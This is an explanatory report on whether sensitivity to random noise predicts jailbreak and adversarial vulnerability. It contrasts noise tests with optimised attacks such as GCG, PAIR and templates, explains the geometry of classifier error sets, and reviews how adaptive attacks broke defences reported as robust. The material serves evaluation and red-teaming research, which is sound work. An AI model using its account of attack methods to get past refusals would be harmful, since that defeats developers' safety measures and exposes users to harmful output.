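# Does sensitivity to random perturbation predict worst-case jailbreak vulnerability?

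## What would it mean for noise sensitivity to predict jailbreak vulnerability?

Robustness, in machine learning, is a model's ability to keep giving correct or safe outputs when its input changes. Researchers can test it by changing the input at random many times and counting how often the model fails, or by searching for a change that makes it fail. Searching usually takes far more effort, so evaluators would like to use random testing as a proxy for it. Here, failure means that a language model complies with a request its developers trained it to refuse, and an input that causes this is called a jailbreak. Most of the vocabulary comes from older work on image classifiers, where it is easier to learn.

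### Noise and attacks on image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". It receives the picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour in each pixel, so each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, which makes 3,072 dimensions.

A random perturbation is a change to the input drawn from a fixed distribution, without any feedback from the model. The most common kind is Gaussian noise, which adds to each number in the input an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The size of a perturbation is usually either its straight-line length or the largest change to any single number, and these can be very different. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence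 of Test Error in Noise* that Gaussian noise in n dimensions has a length close to σ√n. With σ at 0.1, each number in a CIFAR-10 picture typically changes by about 0.1, but the length of the whole perturbation is about 5.5.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier get it wrong. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any point within a ball of radius γ around the original input x that receives the wrong label. Attackers usually find one with the model's gradient, which shows how to change each number in the input to raise the model's error fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and moves the input back into the ball whenever it leaves.

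Adversarial training runs the same search during training. For each training picture, the developer finds the worst perturbation an attack can produce, adjusts the model to reduce its error on the perturbed picture, and repeats.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. It uses the prompt's embeddings to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. One prompt therefore has a distribution of possible answers, so a model that refuses a harmful request on one run may comply on another.

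Testers can add noise either to the text of a prompt or to the embeddings computed from it. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, which is the closest equivalent to adding noise to an image. *SmoothLLM* (2023) proposes a defence that uses noisy copies of the prompt, made by randomly changing characters in the text. Because characters are discrete, the size of this noise is the number of characters changed.

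An optimised attack is a change found by search, using the model's gradients, scores or replies. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses gradients to choose tokens to append to the request. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a second language model reads each reply and rewrites the request, so the attack needs no access to the model's internals. Template attacks instead wrap the request in framings that people wrote beforehand.

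A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another model, then decides whether the attack worked. Under the formal definition in *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker transforms a harmful request into a new prompt, the model answers, and the judge compares the answer with the original request. The judge does not see the transformed prompt, because the transformation might hide what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer within a stated budget.

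### An average and a maximum

Ford and colleagues write E for the error set, meaning all the inputs on which a classifier is wrong. For one input x, the two kinds of test then measure two properties of the same set:

- noise error rate: μ(x) = the probability that x + δ lies in E, when δ is a random perturbation
- adversarial distance: d(x, E) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ over all points x′ in E

Probabilistic robustness, the quantity that Zhang and colleagues benchmark, is 1 − μ(x) for a given noise distribution and size.

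With a language model, failure is a matter of degree. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) measures it by harmful reachability, H(x), the total probability that a model gives to harmful continuations of a prompt x, whether or not one turns up in a test. The noise error rate is then the average of H(x + δ) over random perturbations δ, and the worst case is the maximum of H(x′) over every prompt x′ that the attacker may use. Nobody can compute that maximum, so the paper tracks the highest H(x′) among the prompts that an attacker has found within q queries.

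If an attacker could choose any of the random perturbations used in a noise test, then any failure under noise is also a successful attack, and a noise error rate above zero proves that the model is vulnerable. But a low noise error rate does not prove that the model is safe. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes robustness to "most" perturbations from robustness to "all" of them, and a model can be robust to most while still failing on a few that an attacker could find. How much the two kinds of robustness can differ depends on the shape of the error set. If the set's boundary is flat, the noise error rate determines the exact distance to the nearest error.

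Noise sensitivity is harder to relate to worst-case attacks in language models than in image models. Random noise and attacks on an image usually both alter pixel values, so they can be measured on the same scale. A jailbreak, however, may recast a request as fiction or spread it over several turns of conversation, and random character changes would almost never produce such a text. Any link between noise sensitivity and jailbreak vulnerability must then come from some shared weakness in the model's refusals, which only experiments can establish.

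### Three meanings of "predict"

Noise sensitivity could predict jailbreak vulnerability in three senses. It could rank prompts within one model, if the requests whose refusals fail most often under noise are also the ones that attacks break most easily. It could rank models, if attackers also succeed more often against models with higher noise error rates. Or it could give a number for attack success, either a forecast with some margin of error or a bound that no permitted attack can exceed.

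A tester with a limited budget can use a ranking of prompts to decide which to attack first. A company choosing between two models needs a ranking of models. A developer who wants to argue that a model is safe enough to release needs an estimate of its level of vulnerability, preferably an upper bound.

Invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose a tester measures three models' noise error rates on four harmful prompts, then runs the same attack 100 times on each prompt. Each table cell gives the noise error rate, then the share of attack runs that succeed.

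| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% / 60% | 2% / 70% | 4% / 85% | 9% / 95% | 4% / 77.5% |
| Model B | 4% / 30% | 6% / 40% | 10% / 55% | 20% / 75% | 10% / 50% |
| Model C | 10% / 5% | 15% / 10% | 25% / 20% | 30% / 25% | 20% / 15% |

Within each row, noise error ranks the prompts in the same order as attack success does. Across rows, it ranks the models in reverse order, so Model A looks the most stable but is the easiest to jailbreak. The noise error rate also doesn't determine the attack success rate, since a 4% error rate goes with 85% attack success on Model A and 30% on Model B.

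The usual measure of such agreement is Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which replaces each figure with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks match. It runs from +1 for identical orders through 0 for no relation to −1 for an exact reversal, and it does not depend on the size of the gaps between figures.

The correlation in the table depends on what is being ranked. ρ is +1 for the prompts within each model and −1 for the model averages. Noise sensitivity is therefore informative for a tester working on a single model, although pooling all twelve cells gives a ρ of about −0.45, which could wrongly suggest to that tester that it is misleading.

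Something like this happens with real models. Kapoor and colleagues estimated harmful reachability for 540 pairs of request and template on each of four small open models, and compared it with how often fresh samples from the same prompts were harmful. The rank correlation was between 0.53 and 0.73 in every model. But the order of the models changed between plain requests and jailbreaks. On plain requests, Mistral-7B had by far the highest average reachability, at 0.211 against 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models. With the worst of 18 jailbreak templates for each request, the Qwen models rose to about 0.91 and Mistral only to 0.78. Harmful reachability is not a noise error rate, so these results don't settle anything about noise, but they do show that a score can rank prompts tolerably well within a model without giving a stable ranking of models.

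### What the two tests cost

Default GCG takes 500 steps with 512 model queries per step, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). That makes 256,000 queries for one short string of tokens. A noise test needs far fewer. Dubey and colleagues start with 20 noisy runs per prompt, and *SmoothLLM* typically uses at most 20 noisy copies. At 20 queries per test, the attack takes 12,800 times as many queries, a gap of a little over four orders of magnitude. *SmoothLLM* puts the gap between attack and defence higher, at "five to six orders of magnitude".

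Counting queries also overstates the noise test's advantage, because most GCG queries only score a short string, whereas each noisy copy needs a full written answer for the judge to read. Counting computing operations is fairer. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that generating the one answer at the end of a default GCG run takes less than 0.01% of the run's computation. The whole attack therefore takes more than 10,000 times as much computation as one such answer, or at least 500 times as much as a noise test with 20 of them, leaving out the judge.

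Other attacks need much less computation than GCG. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the average computation per prompt that an attack needs before it succeeds on half of the requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, this was about 400 trillion operations for a shortened GCG, 39 trillion for PAIR and 23 trillion for templates. Kapoor and colleagues ran PAIR with no more than ten queries to the target model, fewer than the 20 in a noise test, though PAIR also needs computation for the model that does the rewriting. A noise test therefore saves little or no computation compared with these attacks, but it follows a fixed procedure that does not depend on an attacker's skill.

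The number of noisy copies a test needs also depends on how small a failure rate the tester wants to detect. If a prompt fails on 1% of random perturbations, 20 noisy copies will show no failures about four times in five.

Even so, developers want shortcuts, because they must test again whenever they change a model's weights or its standing instructions. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, call full evaluation of every configuration impractical. Using 50 attack prompts instead of 2,622, they identified the most vulnerable quarter of 79 models with a detection score of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. Their method, which uses no noise, combines the success rate on the 50 prompts with a comparison to models that other people have already tested. At that sample size, the success rate carries 84%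 of the weight. A noise score would have to compete with this method, which is largely a smaller version of the full test.

### A measured worst case is only the best attack so far

To find out whether noise sensitivity predicts worst-case vulnerability, a researcher must compare the two, but nobody can measure the worst case. Ford and colleagues say that computing the true adversarial distance is infeasible, and report "the nearest error we can find". The true distance may be shorter, and the gap between the two is probably wider for language models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, and concludes that tests of this kind "can only lower-bound" a model's worst behaviour. A measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on the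 true vulnerability, as long as the judge is right.

Measured attack success can be far below a model's worst-case vulnerability. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, using attacks adapted to each defence. Success rose above 90% for most of them. Any proxy that accurately predicted the original figures would have reflected the weakness of the original attacks rather than the models' worst-case vulnerability.

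Measuring vulnerability with a weak attack distorts forecasts and bounds the most, but it can also make rankings wrong, because how far an attack falls short of the worst case varies by prompt and model. In tests by Xu and colleagues, an attack that searches with the model's token probabilities succeeded on 99% of requests to DeepSeek-v3 and on none to Qwen2.5-Max, while an attack that works through several turns of conversation succeeded on 69.5% and 73%, respectively. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had undergone extra safety training, allowing each attack ten queries. GCG's success rate was 36% on the ordinary model and 67% on the safety-trained one, but PAIR reversed the order, with 98% on the ordinary model and 75% on the other. A noise score that ranks these two models correctly for one attack must therefore rank them wrongly for the other.

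## Why can a model survive nearly all noise and still fail on a tiny chosen change?

Most of the answer is geometry. The easiest case is an error set with a flat edge.

### A flat boundary

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The inputs whose total equals the threshold form a flat surface that separates the two labels, and the region on either side is called a half-space. The half-space model assumes that the failures near an input x fill a half-space, however complicated the classifier is elsewhere.

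Here d is the adversarial distance of x, and u is the direction from x straight to the surface. Relating d to the noise error rate μ takes four steps.

1. Moving sideways, parallel to the surface, never causes a failure. A perturbation makes the model fail only if it carries the input at least d in direction u.
2. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so its component along u is a single draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
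3. The chance that this draw reaches d is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with standard deviation 1, falls below t.
4. Solving for d gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The minus sign makes the distance positive, since Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear model that fails on 1% of random perturbations at σ = 0.1. One draw in 100 from the standard bell curve falls below −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the original picture. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. The model classifies 99% of these noisy copies correctly, but a change of 0.23 in the right direction makes it fail.

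Large reductions in the noise error rate also add little distance. To double the distance in this example to 0.47, a developer would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Even with much stronger noise, at σ = 0.6, Ford and colleagues calculate that a distance of 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

### Why high dimension opens the gap

The number of dimensions, n, does not appear in the formula, but it matters because it sets the length of the noise, about σ√n. Random noise spreads that length over all n directions, and only one of them, u, leads straight to the errors. An attacker can make the entire change along u.

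In three dimensions, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 0.17, which is less than the 0.23 to the nearest error, so it would be no surprise that a model survives nearly all of it. A sphere shows the same contrast between low and high dimensions. A plane that cuts off 1% of the surface of an ordinary sphere lies 98% of the radius from the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, the equivalent cut lies only about 4% of the radius from the centre, because nearly all of the surface is close to the equator.

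In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) draw noise uniformly from a ball of radius r around the input. They prove that, with a flat boundary at distance d, the chance of a failure is at most ½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2), where n is the number of input dimensions. This bound falls exponentially as n grows, because a ball of fixed radius leaves less noise for each direction. The half-space formula does not depend on n because it fixes the noise's standard deviation in each direction instead. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a ball with ten times the radius of the adversarial distance, the bound is about 1 in 10 million. The trained networks that Sutton and colleagues tested failed far more often than that, so either their boundaries were not flat at that scale or the attacks had missed the nearest errors.

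Sutton and colleagues show that in their linear model the gradient of the error points exactly along u, so an attacker can find that direction without luck. Random noise rarely exposes the weakness because there is a margin between the inputs and the boundary. When they let the typical margin shrink towards zero as n grows, random perturbations cause failures at a steady rate in any number of dimensions. A small margin that does not shrink makes failures under noise vanishingly rare, but it may still be far too small to stop an attacker.

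### Random directions and curved boundaries

Another way to compare noise with attacks is to pick one random direction and ask how far the input must move along it before the label changes. Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already found a clear difference between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to curved boundaries. With a flat boundary, a random direction typically has only about 1/√n of its length along u. The input must therefore travel about √n times the adversarial distance, or 55 times for CIFAR-10 and nearly 400 times for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. (Fawzi and colleagues write d for the number of dimensions, so they call the factor √d.)

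They also study semi-random noise, a case between random noise and a full attack. The attacker searches a random subspace, which contains every combination of m independent directions, for the smallest change that makes the model fail. A random subspace of m dimensions captures about √(m/n) of the length of u, so the smallest such change is about √(n/m) times the adversarial distance. This estimate is rough for a single direction, which may run almost parallel to the boundary, and becomes more accurate as m grows. An attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times the minimum, which can still be too small to notice.

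This may help explain why attacks without access to gradients work. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) lists several that need few queries because they sample coordinates at random or search only a small subspace. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) confined a gradient attack to random subspaces and found that its success dropped significantly only when it controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. With a limit on the straight-line length of the change, success depended on that limit multiplied by √(m/n), where m/n is the fraction of dimensions the attacker controls, as the flat model predicts. With a limit on the largest change to any single number, success depended on the limit multiplied by m/n, so an attacker controlling 1% of the dimensions would need a limit 100 times larger to match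 one controlling all of them, rather than 10 times larger.

For a curved boundary, the √(n/m) rule holds only if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues find the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it, at the point where the fit is tightest, and define curvature as one divided by that ball's radius. A flat boundary has curvature zero.

A rough calculation shows how gently the boundary must curve for these results to hold. Suppose it curves like a sphere of radius R. At a sideways distance s from the nearest boundary point, the boundary is then about s²/2R away from where a flat one would be. In n dimensions, a random perturbation must be about √n × d long to reach the boundary, where d is the adversarial distance. Nearly all of that movement is sideways, so the shift is about nd²/2R, which is small compared with d only if R is much larger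 than nd/2. The formal condition is stricter. For a single random direction, R must be at least 5n times d, which is over 15,000 times d for CIFAR-10. For a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, R must be at least 500 times d.

Nobody has shown that trained networks meet this condition. Fawzi and colleagues say the curvature is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so they looked at two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which appeared nearly flat except where the regions of several classes meet. Their predictions for semi-random noise came within about 10% of the average measured on four networks, but the smallest subspaces in that comparison had 1% of the dimensions. This supports the rule more strongly for semi-random noise than for pure noise, where the boundary has to stay flat over a much longer distance.

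### Noise with a different shape

The √n factor also depends on the noise being equally strong in every direction. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) instead allow Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the noise varies in each direction and how its components vary together. They scale Σ so that the average squared length of the noise is 1, then find the factor by which the noise must be multiplied before a given share of perturbations changes the label. For a linear classifier with weights w, this factor is the adversarial distance times ‖w‖/‖√Σw‖, up to constants that depend on the chosen share.

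The denominator measures how much of the noise lies along u. If all of it does, the factor is 1 and noise is about as dangerous as an attack. If none of it does, the classifier never fails, however strong the noise. When the noise has no particular relation to u, the factor is again about √n. The half-space formula likewise uses the standard deviation of the noise along u in place of σ. Two noise tests of equal overall strength can therefore give very different error rates on the same input.

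Franceschi and colleagues also study noise drawn uniformly from balls defined by other measures of size. Under one of these measures, each number in the input can change independently by up to a fixed amount. The factor is usually of order √n here too, but it is about 1 for a classifier that uses only one pixel, because the other pixels don't affect its output and the problem is effectively one-dimensional.

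Instead of the curvature condition, they require the boundary near x to lie between two parallel planes. This allows the kinks that many networks have, and the results change only by a small factor if the planes are close together. But the boundary must stay between the planes at least as far out as the noise reaches, which can be √n times the adversarial distance.

### What holds for every error set

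One result needs no assumption about the boundary at all. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers any error set E that noise around x hits with probability μ. In the form that Ford and colleagues use, for any distance t,

P(x + δ lies within t of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

The right-hand side reaches one half when t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so if μ is below one half, at least half of all noisy copies lie within that distance of an error. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half are within about 0.23 of an error and at least 99% are within about 0.47. The bound is exact when the error set is a half-space. Any other error set with the same μ puts the noisy copies at least as close to an error.

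The expression is the same as in the half-space formula, but here it bounds the distance from a typical noisy copy to its nearest error, not the distance from the clean input. Ford and colleagues make this distinction, concluding that errors under noise imply "small adversarial perturbations of noisy images". The clean image is at the centre of the noise, and in 3,072 dimensions practically no noisy copy lands near the centre, so a fact about typical copies need not hold for the clean image.

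Similar theorems replace the noise with the distribution of the data. If a classifier makes some errors, and the data are spread evenly enough over a high-dimensional space, then most inputs must lie close to an error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls this "a warning about geometry", since real images may not be spread out that way. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that images in three datasets were not, because each class filled a share of the space that shrank at least exponentially as the resolution rose. At that rate, one well-known theorem of this kind is uninformative, because its lower bound on the probability that an input lies close to an error is below zero.

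Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures at sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels and found that attacks became easier at higher resolution. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change per pixel value needed for 90% attack success fell by a factor of about 6 on one set of pictures and over 20 on another. The largest pictures have 39 times as many pixel values as the smallest, so the straight-line length of the attack still rose, by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.6. Noise with a fixed σ becomes 6.25 times longer over the same range. The gap between noise and attack therefore widened with dimension, but by less than it would have if the attack length had stayed the same. The researchers leave open whether this comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

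### A spike and a shell

Without an assumption about the shape of the error set, μ does not determine the clean input's adversarial distance, even roughly. Two invented error sets, again with 3,072 dimensions and σ = 0.1, show how much the half-space formula can overestimate or underestimate this distance.

Suppose the failures fill a long cylinder with a radius of 2.77 that starts 0.01 from the clean picture and points directly away from it. A noisy copy lands inside only if the noise moves it sideways by less than 2.77, which is half the noise's typical length. In high dimensions, the length of Gaussian noise barely varies. The standard deviation of that length is only about 0.07 here, and the chance of landing in the cylinder is below 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰.

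The failures could instead fill a shell around the clean picture, made up of every point more than 5.71 away. Noise reaches the shell when it is slightly longer than usual, which happens in 1% of noisy copies. An attacker also has to make a change of 5.71, because the shell is equally far away in every direction. This agrees with the isoperimetric inequality, because a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean picture and so only 0.17 from the shell.

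| Shape of the error set | Noise error rate μ | Distance from clean picture to nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 1% | 0.23 |
| Shell | 1% | 5.71 |
| Spike | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 0.01 |

The picture with the spike would score as by far the safest on a noise test, although it is the easiest to attack. The half-space and the shell would score the same, although the distance to the nearest failure is about 24 times as large in one as in the other.

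Inspecting the boundary only from close up can also be misleading. The spike ends in a flat wall that extends 2.77 to every side, or 277 times the adversarial distance, so anyone searching near the clean picture would see what looks like a half-space. The formula fails because the noise extends beyond the edges of the wall.

Testing at several noise scales partly checks the half-space model, under which −σΦ⁻¹(μ) is the same for every σ. Raising σ from 0.10 to 0.11 reveals the shell, because nearly every copy then fails. Weaker noise reveals the spike, because at σ = 0.04 almost all copies stay within its width and about 40% of them fail. But tests at every scale would miss a spike with a radius of 0.05. Noise weak enough to stay within that width is too weak to reach the tip, 0.01 away, and the error rate never rises above 1 in 10²⁵.

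Noise error rates can rank inputs correctly by their distance to the boundary even if the formula gets the distances wrong, as long as the boundaries have roughly the same shape and the formula is therefore off by a similar factor for every input. Only measurements can show whether trained networks are that regular. Ford and colleagues mention one network, trained to recognise handwritten digits, that resists small attacks unusually well but does worse than an ordinary network under noise. Randomised smoothing doesn't need such assumptions because it changes the model to return the majority answer over many noisy copies of the input.

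### What a test without failures shows

A tester has to estimate the failure rate μ from a limited number of random perturbations. The chance of seeing no failure in N independent draws is (1 − μ)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for μ gives the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N for large N. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered a given side effect. A tester who sees no failures can therefore conclude only that μ is below about 0.3% after 1,000 draws, or below about 14% after 20.

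The same arithmetic applies when the draws are harmful requests to a language model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that no harmful answers to 520 requests puts the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers at 0.57%, and that 2,100 requests, the largest test set it reviews, lower it to 0.14%. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of requests has a 73% chance of giving none on the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 requests.

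Testing many more random draws raises the adversarial distance they support only a little. At σ = 0.1, if the failure region is a half-space, 20 draws without a failure support a distance of at least 0.11, 1,000 draws support 0.27, and a million support 0.45. Supporting a distance of 1, which is less than a fifth of the typical length of the noise, would take about 4 × 10²³ draws.

Increasing the noise until failures appear is more practical. Ford and colleagues look for the σ at which 1% of noisy copies fail and compare it with the distance an attack finds. A few hundred draws are then enough for a rough estimate of μ, but converting that estimate into a distance assumes the boundary is flat as far out as the stronger noise reaches.

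## Do image classifiers that resist noise also resist attacks?

In 2019, Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on five trained networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 pictures and shared one design, but one was trained normally, one adversarially and one on pictures with Gaussian noise. The other two classified photographs from ImageNet, a collection of larger images in 1,000 classes, and only one of them was trained with noise. At the time, the team could find no public ImageNet network that adversarial training had made robust.

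### How well the formula fits

They compared the noise scale σ at which 1% of a picture's noisy copies are misclassified with the distance to the nearest error that the PGD attack found. If the boundary were flat, that distance would be 2.33σ. Most points in their plots lie close to this prediction, so an evaluator who knew only the networks' behavior under noise could have roughly estimated how large a change an attacker needed.

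However, each plotted point is the median of 50 pictures, so the fit describes typical pictures better than individual ones. PGD also searched only up to a distance of 1, so it could not measure longer distances. The adversarially trained network was furthest from the line. Its errors were farther away than the formula predicts, so the formula overstated how easy it was to attack.

The formula can also overestimate the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a panda that the network labelled a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08. For that rate, the formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one reasonably close to that, at 0.189. But an attack aimed at any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The formula would give 0.024 only if the network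 had mislabelled about 38% of the noisy copies.

Noise training and adversarial training both raised the average noise scale and the average distance to an error. Noise training raised the noise scale more, while adversarial training raised the distance more, so even in these experiments the more effective method depended on the measure.

### Noise as a check on defences

Ford and colleagues also used noise to test several published ImageNet defences that had looked strong only because of gradient masking. Most of these alter the picture before the network classifies it, for example by compressing it, reducing the number of brightness levels or resizing it at random. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A quick noise test could therefore have shown the developers that something was wrong, since a defence that really moves errors farther from the original image should normally reduce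 failures under noise too.

This check would have rejected at least one defence that worked. The exception was the digit-recognition network, which was adversarially trained on MNIST's small greyscale images. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which overwrites random pixels, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%.

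This is probably because the network had learned to round each pixel to black or white. Suppose it rounds at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 then can't turn a black pixel white, so rounding erases the attack. Gaussian noise has no such limit, and with σ = 0.3 it pushes about 5% of black pixels past 0.5.

The exception therefore depends on the kind of noise. Robey and colleagues gave an MNIST network similar adversarial training and tested it with uniform noise that never changed a pixel by more than 0.3. The network did well on both tests, with 99.1% accuracy under this noise and 94.5% under the PGD attack. An evaluator who uses noise to test a defence needs to check whether the noise stays within the limits the defence was built for.

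### Training on noise does little against attacks

*PRBench* tests the link between noise and attacks far more broadly, with 229 models, ten network designs and seven image datasets. Its standard noise changes each pixel value independently by a random amount up to a set radius. For each picture that a model labels correctly without noise, the benchmark measures the share of 100 noisy copies that the model still labels correctly. The noise score is the average of these shares. The benchmark also reports accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks, over all pictures, including those the model mislabels without noise.

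These are its results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a network with 18 layers:

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Noise score, radius 0.03 | Noise score, radius 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

Training on noise improved the noise score but left the network defenceless against AutoAttack. Adversarial training improved resistance to both noise and AutoAttack, and raised the noise score more than training on noise did, although it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 11 percentage points. Throughout the benchmark, models trained to resist noise have almost no accuracy under strong attacks, whatever the network or set of pictures, while adversarially trained models do well under noise without having trained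 on it.

Noise training may achieve so little because it rarely produces failures for the network to learn from. The simplest version uses one noisy copy of each picture per pass through the data, and most of the benchmark's models train for 100 passes, so each picture contributes only 100 noisy copies. If one copy in 10,000 fails, about 99 pictures in 100 will never produce a failure during training. PGD searches for failures, so it keeps finding them long after they have become too rare for random sampling to find.

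Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improves resistance to attacks, which seems to conflict with the zero in the table. But they used much stronger noise, with σ up to 0.4, whereas the *PRBench* noise has a standard deviation of about 0.018 in each pixel value. They also measured the distance to the nearest error. That distance can grow several times over, and an attack can still succeed on every picture if it is allowed to go farther. Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on strong noise and found that the networks became much less accurate and remained about as susceptible to attacks.

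Adversarial training does not protect against every kind of random change. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 55% accurate on CIFAR-10 pictures with the most severe loss of contrast, compared with 86% for the ordinary network. Its average accuracy over many kinds of corruption was still higher, at 80.9% against 76.3%. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training instead lowered average accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures, with fog and contrast again among the worst cases. Improved accuracy under pixel noise is therefore poor evidence of how well a network will handle other random changes.

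### Which pictures count

The ranking of training methods can depend on how a noise score counts images that the model misclassifies even without noise. Robey and colleagues count them as failures. Their training method, which concentrates on the noisy copies with the highest loss, had the best accuracy under noise of the ten methods they compared on CIFAR-10, at 93.8%, but the worst accuracy under PGD attack, at 0.7%. The network with PGD adversarial training scored 84.2% under noise and 47.1% under attack.

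*PRBench* includes the same method but leaves out pictures that a model misclassifies without noise. With the noise-focused method, the model correctly classifies at least 99% of noisy copies at radius 0.03 for 92.6% of the remaining pictures, compared with 98.0% with PGD training. Robey and colleagues found the reverse order on the equivalent measure, with 88.6% for the noise-focused method and 82.3% for PGD training. Multiplying the *PRBench* scores by each model's ordinary accuracy counts the misclassified pictures as failures and puts the noise-focused method slightly ahead, at about 83% to 82%.

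At a small radius, noise causes few extra errors, so a score that counts all pictures mostly measures ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so such a score makes the most attack-resistant models look bad. Across the ten CIFAR-10 methods that Robey and colleagues tested, accuracy under noise and accuracy under PGD have a rank correlation of about −0.75, calculated from their published figures. To measure sensitivity to noise, an evaluator should leave out the pictures a model misclassifies without noise, or report them separately.

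### How strong the noise should be

The three ResNet-18 models above all score between 97% and 100% under noise at radius 0.03, but their scores range from 47% to 95% at radius 0.12. The network trained on noise loses much of its apparent robustness when the noise is stronger than any it was trained on, while the adversarially trained network loses very little.

The half-space model indicates roughly how much stronger than an attack this noise must be. If a linear classifier's 3,072 weights follow a normal distribution centered on zero, an attacker who may change each input value by up to 0.03 can shift the classifier's weighted sum about 77 times as far as the standard deviation of the shift from random noise of the same radius. For 1% of noisy copies to fail, the noise radius must then be about 33 times the smallest per-value limit at which an attack succeeds.

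At radius 0.12, noise would therefore make a picture fail 1% of the time only if an attacker could break it with changes of about 0.004 per number. For noise to make a picture fail that often when an attacker needs changes of 0.03, the radius would have to be about 1, the whole range from black to white. Real networks are not linear, but the calculation suggests that a noise test mainly detects pictures that are very close to an error. It can distinguish a model with many such pictures from a model with few, but it reveals little about pictures somewhat farther away.

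Sutton and colleagues measured how often random noise fails to reveal that a picture is vulnerable to attack. They trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and found a successful attack for about 90% of test pictures in a typical pair. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations of each vulnerable picture from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack's length. When the radius was twice that length, the networks misclassified only 0.17% of the vulnerable pictures on at least one draw. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. For ImageNet pictures, which have 49 times as many dimensions, the figure even at ten times the length was only 2.5% for one network and 1.4% for another.

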